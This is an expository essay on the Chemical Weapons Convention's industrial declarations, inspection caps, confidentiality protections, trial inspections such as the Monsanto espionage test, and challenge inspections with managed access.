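The Chemical Weapons Convention lets Schedule 3 producers report their output as one of five ranges: 30 to 200 tonnes, 200 to 1,000, 1,000 to 10,000, 10,000 to 100,000, and above 100,000. When other governments ask the OPCW for its list of declared sites, they receive the names, addresses, main activities and chemicals, but not the range or the purpose of production.

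Companies also report production of unscheduled chemicals in ranges. For a site that makes more than 200 tonnes, the company reports whether the total was under 1,000 tonnes, between 1,000 and 10,000, or above 10,000. For PSF chemicals, it gives a range for each plant, starting with "under 200 tonnes". Companies do not have to name the individual chemicals, which protects a firm whose most valuable secret is a new molecule even more than the ranges do.

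Schedule 2 companies have to report total amounts rather than ranges, although the Office of Technology Assessment expected the OPCW to allow a margin of error of a few percentage points. The reason seems to be the purpose of the inspections. At a Schedule 2 site, inspectors must verify that the declared levels of production, processing and consumption are right and that nobody has diverted the chemical to a weapons programme. They cannot do this accounting with a range. At a Schedule 3 site, their particular aim is to verify that nobody is making Schedule 1 chemicals, so the plant's exact commercial output matters much less.

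Ranges still reduce what the OPCW can check. A company that made 900 tonnes of a Schedule 3 chemical and sold 250 to ordinary customers would report the same range as a company that made and sold 250, so the OPCW could not tell from the declaration that 650 tonnes were missing. Negotiators accepted this for chemicals that industry produces in huge volumes, where even careful accounting could be off by many tonnes.

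The ranges do not always hide how much a company produces. Each government must report the total quantity of every Schedule 3 chemical that the country produced, imported and exported, and the treaty does not provide ranges for these totals. If a country has only one producer of a chemical, the national production total is that company's output, so the range on the plant's form conceals nothing from anyone who can see both figures.

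### Two plants making 150 and 250 tonnes

Suppose two companies make phosphorus trichloride, a Schedule 3 chemical, at separate sites. One plant makes 150 tonnes a year and the other makes 250, and neither company expects its output to change.

Both companies produce more than 30 tonnes, so both have to declare the name and owner of the site, its address, the plant's location and main activities, the identity of the chemical and the purpose of production. Each reports its output only as a range, 30 to 200 tonnes for the smaller company and 200 to 1,000 for the larger.

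Only the larger plant is open to routine inspection, because only its output exceeds 200 tonnes. The OPCW can tell this from the declared range without knowing whether the plant made 250 tonnes or 950. The smaller plant could still face a challenge inspection.

Suppose the treaty had used a range of 100 to 500 tonnes. Both companies would declare the same range, and the OPCW could not tell which site it had a right to inspect. It might select the smaller plant by mistake, and the company could rightly refuse. Or it might ask both companies for their exact output, but then the range would no longer keep their output confidential. A company near the threshold could also claim to be below it without contradicting its declaration.

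A break at 200 tonnes avoids all this. The OPCW learns whether a site can be inspected, which is all it needs to choose sites, and a competitor who saw the declaration would learn little else. The drafters did the same for PSF chemicals, ending the first range at 200 tonnes because inspection begins there. They did not need such a break for other unscheduled chemicals, since every site on that list makes more than 200 tonnes and is open to inspection.

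If the smaller company planned to raise its output from 150 to 210 tonnes, it would have to forecast the higher range before the year began, and its site would become open to inspection. The change of range would also suggest that the company was expanding. But a plant going from 250 to 900 tonnes would stay in the same range, so a much larger expansion could go unnoticed.

### The industry's proposal for wider inspections

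The CMA had opposed wider checks in 1987. But in June 1991 it joined its foreign counterparts in proposing that every chemical plant capable of making warfare agents or their precursors be open to random inspection, whether or not it handled a scheduled chemical.

The associations had commercial reasons for wanting the change. Plants that made the listed dual-use chemicals were mostly in Western countries, so a system limited to them would have left Western companies with most of the inspections. Competitors elsewhere could have made other products in similar equipment without being inspected. The broader system would spread inspections more evenly among member states, and over so many sites that any one company would seldom be inspected.

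There was also a good security argument for opening other capable plants to inspection. A government planning to cheat would be unwise to use a plant already on the OPCW's Schedule 2 list, and inspections would make the other plants less attractive places to cheat. The associations made their offer on the condition that negotiators develop inspection procedures that let companies protect their legitimate business interests.

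The new position was more consistent with the CMA's earlier one than it looks, because random selection from a large pool reduced the risk to any individual company. Random selection did not answer the CMA's objection that no routine system could be foolproof, but the association seems to have become more willing to accept an imperfect system once it would do less harm to its members.

The large companies' proposal would have spread inspections among other American businesses as well as foreign competitors. Early estimates put the number of American plants above the declaration threshold at 200 to 300 for Schedule 2, about 1,000 for Schedule 3 and at least 10,000 for unscheduled organic chemicals. Some of the 10,000 belonged to members of the CMA, but many must have belonged to smaller firms that had not followed the talks and had no say in the proposal.

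### Who narrowed the proposal

The US government at first favoured the industry's plan. It then became concerned that a definition based on capability might give international inspectors routine access to some highly sensitive military facilities that produced or stored chemicals covered by the treaty. The Office of Technology Assessment reported that American negotiators therefore sought a narrower definition of the facilities open to routine inspection. The chemical companies were willing to accept more inspection here than their government was.

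Some developing countries also wanted a narrower system because they feared that inspections would harm their new chemical industries. Their objection was harder to meet than the American one, because the associations had proposed the expansion so that plants in more countries would share the burden. A special rule protecting a few military sites might in principle have met the American objection.

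The delegations were still far apart in June 1992, according to the chairman's note. Some wanted a "deep and narrow" system with intensive inspections at a few plants, and others wanted a "broad and shallow" one with lighter inspections at many. A third group wanted nothing beyond the Schedule 3 plants. The industry's proposal was closest to the "broad and shallow" position.

The chairman decided on wide declarations and limited inspections. Producers of unscheduled organic chemicals would be declared, but inspectors would have limited access to their sites and would concentrate on the PSF plants. These inspections would begin in the fourth year after the treaty took effect, unless members decided otherwise in the third year based on their experience. The treaty took effect in April 1997, so by default inspections would begin in spring 2000.

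The chairman kept the wide declarations partly because of trade. The treaty also promised economic and technological cooperation, and developing countries had long complained about export controls on chemicals. He thought that confidence in civilian industry would help settle the dispute over those controls, and that limiting the treaty to the scheduled chemicals might undermine that confidence. The wide declarations therefore offered a possible benefit to some developing countries that disliked the inspections.

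The note acknowledges that the Schedule 3 inspection thresholds were near the high end of the figures under discussion. Several delegations had consistently questioned these thresholds and other features of the draft, including the decision to cover only producers and the limits on inspectors' access. Much of the Schedule 3 text came from a paper that twelve delegations had submitted on 4 June. The note does not mention the chemical associations here, so it is difficult to tell how much of the result was due to them and how much to the governments' own preferences.

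The final system covers far more plants than a treaty limited to the schedules would have, but fewer than the associations proposed. The main difference is that it selects plants by the tonnage they produce, whereas the associations had proposed selecting them by what they could make. A small batch plant may be able to switch products easily and still produce too little to be listed.

### The national cap and the chance of a visit

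The treaty limits how many inspections a country can receive each year at its Schedule 3 sites and its other chemical production facilities. The two groups share one limit, which the Chemical Weapons Convention sets at three plus 5 percent of the declared sites in both groups, or 20, whichever is lower. If *N* is the number of declared sites, the formula is:

maximum inspections = the smaller of (3 + 0.05 × *N*) and 20

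A state with 100 sites can receive 3 + 5 = 8 inspections a year. If each goes to a different site, the average chance of a visit is 8 percent a year. For a state with 1,000 sites, the first part of the formula gives 3 + 50 = 53, so the limit of 20 applies and the average chance is 2 percent.

| Declared sites | 3 plus 5 percent | Maximum inspections | Average yearly chance | One visit every |
|---|---|---|---|---|
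| 20 | 4 | 4 | 20% | 5 years |
| 100 | 8 | 8 | 8% | 12.5 years |
| 340 | 20 | 20 | 5.9% | 17 years |
| 1,000 | 53 | 20 | 2% | 50 years |
| 10,000 | 503 | 20 | 0.2% | 500 years |

These figures hold only if the OPCW uses its whole allowance, which it need not do. They are also averages over all declared sites, including those above the declaration threshold but below the inspection threshold, which cannot receive a routine visit. If 20 of the 100 sites in the example were too small to inspect, the other 80 would share the eight visits, and their average chance would rise to 10 percent. An individual site's chance may differ from this average because the selection software takes account of geography and each site's characteristics.

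Above 340 sites, the limit stays at 20 inspections a year. The United States reached that ceiling, and its regulations allow no more than 20 inspections a year for the two groups combined (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2021).

The shared limit was particularly useful to American producers of Schedule 3 chemicals. If 20 inspections were spread over the roughly 1,000 plants in the early estimate, the average chance of inspection would be 2 percent. Adding 10,000 other plants would reduce it to less than 0.2 percent. The real figures would differ, because the estimates count plants while the cap counts sites, and because many Schedule 3 plants were too small to inspect. Still, a company that disliked inspections could sensibly ask for more plants to be open to them, since this would lower its own chance of being inspected.

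The formula was less favorable to small chemical industries. A country with 20 declared sites receives fewer inspections than the United States, but each of its sites may be much more likely to be inspected. The associations had argued that wide coverage would share the burden more fairly among states, but the burden on a company in a small developing country could easily be heavier than on a large American competitor.

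The low odds also weaken the system as a deterrent. Suppose a government hides weapons production at one of 1,000 declared sites, and each site has a 2 percent chance of a visit each year, regardless of earlier visits. The probability that inspectors visit the right site within ten years is about 18 percent. With 100 sites and a yearly chance of 8 percent, it is about 57 percent. Inspectors who visited the right site would still have to notice something wrong. The cap does not restrict challenge inspections, but another government would have to suspect the site before asking for one.

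The national cap on inspections does not apply to Schedule 2 companies. Every site above the inspection threshold must receive an initial visit, preferably within three years of the treaty taking effect, and further visits at a frequency that depends on the risk. Schedule 2 companies must also report their exact output. The small specialty firms among them had the most to lose from a stolen process, but they got neither the cap nor the less exact reporting that the treaty allowed makers of bulk chemicals.

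## What inspectors could see, copy and sample inside a plant

Companies that handled Schedule 2 chemicals could expect regular visits, so protecting their trade secrets depended largely on what happened once inspectors were inside. The Office of Technology Assessment described a routine inspection in which inspectors look at the production equipment, audit the plant's records and, where necessary, take chemical samples. No single check is enough, because standard reactors can make nerve agent, a dishonest company can falsify its records, and a clean sample may only show that somebody washed the equipment.

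### Arrival and the facility agreement

The Office of Technology Assessment expected a typical team to have six to ten members, including a chemical engineer, a process engineer, an analytical chemist and interpreters. The inspectors might bring portable instruments and computers and split into smaller groups. Plant staff would escort them, sometimes with US officials. A large manufacturer could easily find enough escorts, but a firm with 40 employees might have only two or three people who understood the process well enough to know what a visitor should not see.

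American chemical plants had dealt with inspectors for years, nearly all from American agencies. The exceptions came from the British Medicines Control Agency, which inspected the US plants of a few drug companies that made sterile products for sale in Britain. It gave one or two months' notice and could not release any information about a company without its permission. The treaty's international teams would give only a few days' notice.

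On the first visit to a Schedule 2 site, the team assesses how much risk the plant poses, which determines how often and how thoroughly later teams will inspect it. The OPCW and the government also negotiate a facility agreement, with the plant's owners closely involved. The agreement lists the areas that inspectors may enter, the points where they may take samples and the records they may audit. It also sets safety rules and the terms for escorts. It can exclude research laboratories, pilot plants and production units that have nothing to do with the listed chemical.

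This arrangement suited companies because an owner could settle a dispute about a sensitive reactor in advance, with its own government taking part, rather than during the inspection. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, reported that the chemical industry strongly supported the idea.

*CWC Industry Outreach III* (Burck and Snyder, 1995) reproduces the scripts of government seminars for chemical companies. One speaker said that US negotiators had defended the industry's positions on facility agreements, business secrets and limits on intrusiveness, and that these positions were now part of the treaty. The government wanted the companies' cooperation, so it had an incentive to emphasise how much it had done for them, but the claim about facility agreements fits the outcome.

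Sweden objected to the cost. It proposed dropping the facility agreements and opening more plants to inspection. This would have had one advantage for the companies, because the OPCW would not have needed to store detailed information about their plants. A facility agreement is sensitive because it shows which parts of the plant the owner most wants to hide. But Greco pointed out that without the agreements, the treaty would have needed much more detailed rules on confidentiality.

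The negotiators kept the requirement for an agreement at Schedule 2 sites, unless the OPCW and the government both consider one unnecessary. At other sites, managers work out an informal plan with the inspectors when they arrive, although a government can choose to negotiate a full agreement.

The agreements can also weaken verification. If a government knows that inspectors will never enter a certain pilot plant, it could make a small quantity of agent there. The Office of Technology Assessment therefore wanted the agreements to leave inspectors some freedom. The agreements might, for instance, allow random sampling of undeclared vessels connected to a declared reactor. The agency took this suggestion from the report on the second US trial inspection.

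Inspectors who become suspicious can ask to go beyond the agreement. The managers may refuse, but they must then satisfy the inspectors another way, perhaps by showing them more records or by covering the sensitive equipment before walking them through. The agency thought inspectors would seldom make unreasonable requests because they would want to avoid controversy. That caution might also discourage them from asking a hostile government for access they reasonably need.

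### The tour

A drum's label or a shipping document can reveal the purity of a raw material and the name of the supplier. An instrument panel may show the exact temperature and pressure of a reaction. Inspectors rarely need these details to establish that a plant isn't making a weapon, and most of them are easy to hide. A company can put tape over a gauge, turn a drum so its label faces the wall, switch off computers or move an object to another room.

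The layout of the pipes is harder to hide. Piping and instrumentation diagrams show how the vessels, valves and gauges connect, and an engineer who saw both the diagrams and the plant could deduce some of the flow rates and operating conditions. A company can plan the inspectors' route to avoid unrelated equipment and put screens or boxes around the most sensitive items, but it can't cover a whole production line. Covering a control panel may also interfere with production.

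The Office of Technology Assessment advised companies to decide exactly what was secret about each item, such as its size, shape or existence. The right protection depends on which it is. A box can hide the shape of a reactor vessel, but if the secret is that the company uses an extra vessel at that stage, a large box on the production line may reveal it.

The treaty allows these precautions. It requires inspectors to avoid undue intrusion into legitimate chemical activities, and it entitles companies to take steps to protect their secrets. In the 1991 draft that Greco examined, the inspected state could take protective measures on its own initiative, as long as it still demonstrated compliance. A company that covers a machine therefore has to offer the inspectors another way to answer their question.

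Preparation costs money, and the Office of Technology Assessment expected most companies to do only what they had to. It also thought firms without a careful plan might waste money by protecting too much, such as by building a shroud where a strip of tape would do. The US Defense Department already had a programme to help military contractors prepare for arms control inspections. Ordinary chemical manufacturers had no equivalent, so the Office suggested a civilian version, along with tax breaks, government-supplied shrouds and arrangements for companies to pool resources.

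### The records

Production records arguably posed the greatest risk. A batch producer's full record of a single run can come close to a recipe, with the ingredients, the order in which workers added them, and the time and temperature of each step.

The industry wanted inspectors to see only what they needed to verify compliance. The Office of Technology Assessment understood the treaty to work roughly this way, with facility agreements and agreed guidelines determining which records a team could examine. Companies could screen those records for confidential material and should not have to open their files on temperatures, pressures, catalysts, reaction times, yields, product mix, suppliers or customers. Inspectors were to use an audit to answer specific questions, not to go on "fishing expeditions".

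This rule is hard to apply to yields. One purpose of an audit is to calculate a rough materials balance, which compares the raw materials a plant consumed with the product it made and shipped. Suppose a company declares that it made 100 tonnes of a Schedule 2 chemical, and its records show that it used 130 tonnes of the main raw material. Even without seeing the company's yield records, anyone with both figures can work out that the process needs 1.3 tonnes of raw material for each tonne of product. The company wants to keep this measure of efficiency from its rivals.

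The company could offer a figure rounded to the nearest 10 tonnes. The inspectors would know only that it had used between 125 and 135 tonnes, so the ratio would lie between 1.25 and 1.35. That range is wide enough to hide an advantage of a few percent, but it would also hide about 5 tonnes of extra raw material, enough to make nearly 4 tonnes of undeclared product. A better solution is to show the inspectors the exact figures at the plant and let them record only whether the amounts balance, although the secret then depends on the inspectors' discretion.

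Many plants make listed and unlisted chemicals from the same raw materials. The Office of Technology Assessment suggested that these companies keep separate accounts for the listed chemicals, so that an audit would not expose the rest of their business. A second system would be expensive to set up, but it would make later declarations easier and probably save money eventually. The agency acknowledged that some inspection teams might still insist on seeing all the production records to check the separate ones. This would be reasonable, because a company that was diverting a chemical would be unlikely to record the missing batches in the separate accounts.

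### The samples

Sampling can reveal what a tour and an audit miss. The usual method combines gas chromatography, which separates a mixture into its components, with mass spectrometry, which identifies each component from the masses of its fragments. It can detect traces of a warfare agent or its breakdown products in a production line, waste or even on the walls and floor.

An instrument that sensitive also detects chemicals unrelated to weapons. Residue from a valve or seal may reveal what else the company makes with the same equipment, including, for a custom producer, a product it makes in confidence for another customer. In 1990 East Germany submitted a paper to the negotiators on using trace analysis to exploit such "memory effects" during challenge inspections. The residue is valuable to an inspector and worrying to the company because it shows what the plant was doing before the inspection.

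One protection is to restrict where inspectors take samples. If a company uses a secret catalyst, it can provide samples of the raw material and the finished product but not of the mixture in between, which contains the catalyst. Another is to restrict what inspectors can learn from the analysis. The Office of Technology Assessment wrote that a company may ask for all analysis to take place on site and to determine only whether chemicals controlled by the treaty are present. Inspectors would learn, for example, whether a sample contained sarin or a sarin precursor, but not what else was in it.

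The Conference on Disarmament's *Report of the Ad Hoc Committee on Chemical Weapons* (1991) lists the analysis of industrial samples among the subjects that the committee discussed with industry representatives on 25–27 June 1991. West Germany and Britain had proposed an additional kind of routine visit, called an ad hoc inspection. In a paper on these inspections, CEFIC had asked that they verify only that a plant was not making Schedule 1 chemicals, partly to protect confidential information. According to Greco, most Western governments thought the visits would be effective only if they also covered Schedules 2 and 3. The final rules for Schedule 3 sites are close to CEFIC's position, since inspectors there mainly look for signs of Schedule 1 production.

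A test that reports only listed chemicals protects the secret formula of a new pesticide, but it also won't reveal a new chemical weapons agent, which the treaty bans even if it isn't listed. The families of agents that members added to Schedule 1 in 2019 could have passed such a test before then, unless it found a listed precursor or breakdown product.

The right to ask for analysis on site is also not a right to veto sending samples elsewhere. A cheat might clean the equipment and also use the same reactors to make a similar commercial product, such as the pesticide methyl parathion instead of sarin. The Office of Technology Assessment noted that if the on-site results are inconclusive, the team may send a sample to an outside laboratory for more sophisticated tests. Congress later barred inspectors from sending samples taken in the United States to laboratories abroad.

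### What the inspectors took away

Inspectors need notes to write their report, and the next team may need the same drawings to find its way around. In the second US trial, reported in June 1990, the host company put a locked container on the site to hold sensitive documents and drawings for later visits. The inspectors took away some calculations and sketches, but no confidential drawings, piping diagrams or operating procedures left the plant.

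Nuclear inspections offered a precedent, since the model agreement for non-nuclear states provided for inspectors to examine information on the premises of the inspected state. Greco found a similar idea in a draft system for classifying information under the chemical treaty. The system's fourth and strictest category was for information that inspectors could not take out of the plant.

A locked container makes copying much harder and keeps drawings out of the files in The Hague, where more people might see them, but an inspector may still remember what he read. Because inspectors can consult every document, the container interferes with verification very little, and less than most of the other protections do.

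The table sets out the main protections, based mostly on the account by the Office of Technology Assessment.

| Stage | What could leak | Protection | What the treaty allows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | Anything on the site that the team asks to see | Facility agreement | Required for Schedule 2 unless both sides waive it, optional elsewhere |
| Tour | Suppliers, temperatures, pressures, pipe layout | Escorts, covers, a planned route | Yes, if inspectors can settle their questions in another way |
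| Records | Yields, process conditions, customers | Only records needed to check compliance | Largely, within the facility agreement and agreed guidelines |
| Samples | Catalysts, other products made in the same equipment | Analysis on site, for listed chemicals only | The company may ask, but the team can send samples to an outside laboratory |
| Report | Drawings, diagrams, operating procedures | Storage in a locked container at the plant | By arrangement with the OPCW |

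### The trial inspections

Governments tested draft procedures at real sites for years before they finished the treaty. Australia sent the Geneva negotiators a report on a trial in its chemical industry in June 1986, more than a year before the Soviet Union accepted short-notice inspections. It later submitted a report on a national trial inspection (Australia, 1989).

By then many other governments were doing the same. The list of documents from the Conference on Disarmament (1990) includes more than a dozen reports on trials. Austria, Yugoslavia, Egypt and India each reported a national trial, France reported its second, and Canada held one at a single small-scale facility. Others practised challenge inspections, including East Germany and Czechoslovakia, both at chemical plants. In 1991 Spain reported a trial in its civil chemical industry and France another at an industrial facility.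 Britain practised challenge inspections at civil chemical plants, and Germany at a large chemical site. The United States submitted reports on its third and fourth trials that August.

Greco concluded from these exercises that cooperation between the inspectors, the inspected state and the plant was essential for solving confidentiality problems quickly and well, as several of the reports had found. He therefore preferred a West German proposal to select plants at random over a British one based on quotas. A company that knew it had been selected at random would have less reason to feel accused.

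The lesson is sensible, but the trials could not show what would happen without cooperation. Governments that wanted the procedures to succeed ran the exercises, and the hosts had good reason to help and presumably no weapons to hide. The trials were therefore a better test of whether an honest company could protect its secrets than of whether inspectors could catch a dishonest one. Most were also not designed to find out how much a spy could learn.

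### The Monsanto test

In the third US trial, at a Monsanto Agricultural Company plant in Luling, Louisiana, the team included a Monsanto chemical engineer who was unfamiliar with how the plant operated. He was assigned to collect as much useful confidential information as he could during the inspection.

He looked at the equipment, went through the plant's records, and worked out enough about the production process to save a competitor significant development time and money. The United States reported the result to the Conference on Disarmament on 14 August 1991, while negotiators were still working on the inspection rules.

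The Office of Technology Assessment warned that this might be a worst case. The engineer spent two and a half days on his assignment and had no ordinary inspection duties. His escorts watched him less closely than they watched the rest of the team. A real inspector who spent hours copying gauge readings while colleagues carried out the inspection would probably attract attention.

But two and a half days is well within the four-day limit at a Schedule 2 site. An industrial-security specialist told the agency that a real spy would arrive with extensive knowledge of the plant and a list of specific questions. The Monsanto engineer did not know how this plant worked, so a real spy might have done better. He did work for the company that owned the plant, though, and his knowledge of the company's methods may have helped him interpret what he saw.

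The test also involved only one engineer at one plant. The agency's summary does not estimate how much a competitor would save, or separate what the engineer learned from the equipment from what he learned from the records. If he learned most of it from the records, stricter limits on audits would have solved much of the problem without restricting the tour. Monsanto, which hosted the test, also had an interest in the result. Its executive Will Carpenter chaired the CMA's work group, and the finding supported the company's case.

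The test still shows that a competent engineer could learn something valuable from an inspection if the company did not supervise him properly. That is a good argument for escorts and limits on records, but the test didn't show how well those protections would have worked, because the engineer's escorts gave him unusual freedom.

### How much espionage inspections would add

The Office of Technology Assessment knew about the Luling result when it concluded in 1993 that inspections "may only marginally increase the threat" of industrial espionage. The two findings are compatible because the trial tested how much a spy could learn once inside, while the agency was judging how likely anyone was to send one.

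Arithmetic supports the agency's view that a rival would find it easier to bribe an employee than an inspector. The agency expected the OPCW to have between 250 and 400 inspectors. Suppose there are 320, they work in teams of eight, and the OPCW assigns them at random. A corrupt inspector then has a 2.5 percent chance of being on any particular team. If the OPCW visits a Schedule 2 plant twice a year, the most the treaty allows, he has about a 22 percent chance of inspecting it at least once in five years. At a Schedule 3 plant with a 2 percent yearly chance of inspection, his five-year chance is about 0.25 percent.

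The argument that a rival could bribe an employee instead is weaker against leaks that don't begin with a rival looking for a particular secret. The agency described two such leaks. An inspector might join the OPCW with honest intentions, come across something valuable and offer it to a former employer. He wouldn't need to reach any particular plant, and over several years he would see many. Industry officials also worried that an inspector with no intention of stealing anything might talk to colleagues about a clever process, and that the information could eventually reach a competitor.

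"Marginally" is also relative to how much spying already took place, which the small 1992 survey could not establish. A small increase across the industry could still be disastrous for one firm. The agency thought the losses would depend on factors including how often inspectors visited, how much access they had, how much they already knew, and whether anyone would pay for the information. A small Schedule 2 producer with a single valuable process could be vulnerable on most of these.

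The agency's advice is easier to accept than its estimate. Companies that improved their ordinary security to prepare for inspections would also be better protected against thieves unconnected to the treaty. If employees and business rivals were the main danger, the preparations might prevent more theft than the inspections caused.

The CMA eventually reached a similar conclusion in public. Its president, Fred Webber, told the Senate in 1997 that the treaty was no threat to American business. He said the industry had begun with many of the same worries as the treaty's critics, but had helped develop the inspection procedures and had repeatedly put them to "live-fire tests". His statement isn't an independent check on the agency's estimate, because he wasn't responding to it and the CMA was by then campaigning for ratification. But the CMA's members would have borne much of the loss if he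 was wrong.

The White House Working Group on the Chemical Weapons Convention (1997) stated in *Industry, business support CWC* that the CMA had tested the treaty's protections against industrial espionage in seven full trial inspections at chemical facilities, and that the protections were strong. It gave no results from the trials. One of them was presumably the Luling inspection, in which the man assigned to spy had succeeded.

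## Challenge inspections and managed access

The Chemical Weapons Convention's article on suspected violations, *Consultations, Cooperation and Fact-Finding*, lets a member state request an inspection of any place under another member's control, whether a pesticide plant, a missile depot or a private house. The tonnage thresholds and the national cap do not apply, so OPCW inspectors could visit even a company that made too little of any chemical to declare it. The inspected state may not turn the team away, but it can limit what the inspectors see. Governments argued over those limits until the last months of the talks.

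### The retreat from unrestricted access

Routine visits would cover only declared facilities. In February 1984, the United Kingdom's *Verification and Compliance* called a challenge procedure essential for dealing with cheating that those visits would not reveal. Two months later, the United States presented its draft treaty, which included short-notice inspections that a state could not refuse. Vice President George Bush told the delegates that no sensible government would sign a treaty unless it could verify that it was getting what it had contracted for.

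The American demand may have seemed fairly safe while Moscow was certain to reject it. When the Soviet Union accepted the principle in August 1987, Western governments had to consider what foreign inspectors might see at their own bases. *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990) listed some of the possible sites, including a nuclear missile assembly plant, a communications facility and a military command complex. Graham Cooper, who was technical adviser to the British delegation in Geneva, pointed out that a government could not plausibly deny that a secret site existed once another state had asked to inspect it.

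The delegates also tried to make the procedure sound less hostile. By August 1990 they had agreed to call it "inspection on request", though the final treaty went back to "challenge inspection". The committee chairman's consultations on the procedure itself were inconclusive that summer.

In 1991 the United States backed away from its original position. On 15 July it joined Australia, Britain and Japan in submitting a recommended text on challenge inspections. American negotiators also insisted on a clause to protect constitutional rights, and they narrowed the rules on routine inspections to keep foreigners out of sensitive military facilities. The United States most likely changed its position because its officials had come to see the inspections as a risk to their own secrets as well as a way to catch other governments cheating.

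The remaining disagreements were still wide in June 1992, when the committee's chairman explained his compromise to the Conference on Disarmament.

| Disputed point | Positions in Geneva | Chairman's compromise |
|---|---|---|
| Time for the inspected state to prepare | A few hours, 72 hours, 144 hours, even six months | 48 hours normally, 120 at most |
| Access | Nearly unrestricted, or full but managed, or only an overflight in exceptional cases | Full access, managed where the state has unrelated secrets |
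| Power to stop a request | None for the executive council, or an inspection only if two thirds of the council approve | Three quarters of the council can stop it within 12 hours |
| Observer from the accusing state | A right to send one, or none | Only if the inspected state agrees |
| Quotas on requests | For and against | None |
| Verdict afterwards | A formal decision, or none | The council reviews the report and can act without a formal verdict |

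The voting rule makes a large difference to how easily a suspected state can avoid an inspection. The chairman expected a council of 40 members. If two thirds of them had to approve each inspection, it would need 27 votes, and 14 members could block it by voting against or abstaining. Under the compromise, 30 members, more than twice as many, have to vote against an inspection to stop it, and they may do so only if they consider the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty.

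### The timetable

A government that wants a challenge inspection must name the state it suspects, describe the possible violation and provide the information behind its concern. It can withhold the exact location until shortly before the OPCW must pass it on. It can also ask in advance whether a team is available, so that the request doesn't become public while the inspectors are busy elsewhere. No citizen of either state may serve on the team.

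The Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX* sets the deadlines, most of which run from the team's arrival at an airport or other point of entry. The last column shows the latest time for each step if the team lands at noon on a Monday.

| Step | Time limit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW tells the state which site it will inspect | At least 12 hours before arrival | Start of Monday |
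| State begins recording vehicles that leave the site | 12 hours after arrival | End of Monday |
| State accepts the requested perimeter or proposes another | 24 hours | Noon on Tuesday |
| Team reaches the perimeter | 36 hours | End of Tuesday |
| Team gets access inside the requested perimeter | 108 hours | End of Friday |
| Inspection ends | 84 hours long, unless the state agrees to more | Noon the next Tuesday, if it began with access |

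The accusing state draws the perimeter around the site. It must run at least 10 metres outside any building and cannot cut through a security fence. The inspected state can propose a different perimeter, but this must enclose the whole of the original. The two sides may then negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they fail to agree, the inspected state's perimeter becomes final. This gains the inspected state time, but the inspectors must still get access inside the original perimeter by the 108-hour deadline.

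Meanwhile, the inspectors can work outside the boundary, in a band up to 50 metres wide. They can take samples of air, soil and effluent, photograph the exits, and check departing vehicles. They may not search people or the private cars people leave in.

A plant that its government has declared for scheduled chemicals gets much less time to prepare than an undeclared site. If the requested area is within the declared boundary, the team must reach the plant within 24 hours of arriving in the country, and the briefing before it goes in may last no more than three hours. With the minimum notice of 12 hours, the plant has to open within 39 hours of the notice, whereas an undeclared site can take up to 120.

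### What the inspected state may hide

At the briefing, the hosts point out any equipment, documents and areas that they consider sensitive and unrelated to the suspected violation. The inspectors then draw up a plan, and the two sides negotiate access place by place. The treaty gives examples of what the hosts may do:

- remove sensitive papers from offices
- cover displays, stores and equipment, including computers
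- log off computer systems and switch off instruments that display data
- limit the analysis of samples to whether scheduled chemicals or their breakdown products are present
- let the inspectors choose a certain number or percentage of buildings or rooms, instead of entering all of them
- in exceptional cases, admit only individual inspectors to part of the site.

In return, the hosts must make "every reasonable effort" to show that whatever they have covered or closed has nothing to do with the suspected violation. Suppose the inspectors are looking for nerve gas shells in a building that also holds a secret radar. The hosts can put a sheet over the radar and let the inspectors search the rest of the room. If the inspectors suspect the sheet is hiding shells, the hosts might lift one corner or find another way to show that it isn't.

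The inspectors, too, should begin with the least intrusive methods they think acceptable, and they may not keep material that turns out to be irrelevant. But the hosts are only required to make an effort, so they can do everything the treaty requires and the inspectors can still leave unsure what the hosts had covered.

### The trial inspections at military sites

The British government tested these ideas at some of its most secret sites. In June 1989 a minister, William Waldegrave, told Parliament that he had given the Geneva negotiators a paper on a programme of trial inspections at military facilities (Hansard, 1989). The programme was meant to find out whether Britain could demonstrate its compliance while protecting national security (Hansard, 1990).

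The early trials went badly. The hosts had no chemical weapons to hide, but they behaved as if they did. Cooper recounts that they granted access only gradually, and the inspectors grew frustrated at having to fight for it repeatedly. When the inspectors finally got into a building and found it empty, they became more suspicious and demanded still more access.

The British solution was random selective access, in which the hosts limit how many places the inspectors may enter but let the inspectors choose them. At a Royal Air Force station that stored nuclear weapons, the hosts offered entry to 20 percent of the bunkers. Some of the bunkers the inspectors chose contained nuclear weapons. While staff covered the sensitive features, the inspectors waited outside and checked that nobody carried anything away. They never learned the contents of all the bunkers.

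The hosts went further at a site that designed and made nuclear weapon components. They divided one especially sensitive building into about forty zones, which did not always match the rooms, and let the inspectors choose up to 20 percent of the zones. In the most secret zones, they repeated the process with sub-zones. They also covered equipment, but kept the covered areas to sizes they judged too small to contain anything relevant to the treaty. Although one of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, the team could not work out what the building was for or how much material it handled.

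Cooper overstated the case in arguing that the free choice of zones practically ruled out the presence of chemical weapons in any of them. If a government had hidden weapons in one zone out of forty, inspectors who chose eight would have only a 20 percent chance of finding them. The chance of choosing at least one zone with weapons would rise to about 69 percent if five zones held them, and about 92 percent if ten did. Random selection is therefore much better at detecting a large stockpile than a small cache, although even a 20 percent risk of exposure might deter a cautious government.

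The trials also showed that preparation makes cooperation easier. Cooper advised governments to decide before any inspection exactly which part of a missile or a room they had to hide. They could then open with a restrictive offer and relax it if the inspectors were not satisfied. He thought inspectors would also leave sooner if their hosts were helpful, which would itself help protect secrets.

Other governments chose their sites more cautiously. France held its first practice challenge inspection in June 1990 at an army ammunition depot that it described as "not particularly sensitive", and concluded that more trials were needed. Several countries then held joint trials, which could test whether a host was as open with foreign officials as with its own. The papers submitted to the Conference on Disarmament in 1991 include a report from Canada and the Netherlands on a joint trial in January,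 one from Germany and Britain on two more in February, and another from Poland and the Soviet Union in August. The British trials remain the best evidence that the inspection procedure could protect a very sensitive site, though like the industrial trials they could not show whether it would catch a violator.

### Defence ministries and the chemical industry

The chemical associations had good reason to want managed access, and they later took some credit for the treaty's protections. But the Office of Technology Assessment thought military and intelligence secrets mattered more, particularly in challenge inspections.

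The order of the British trials supports this view. Britain gave the negotiators its analysis of the trials at government facilities in July 1990, in *Verification of the Chemical Weapons Convention*. Its paper on practice challenge inspections at civil chemical plants followed in June 1991.

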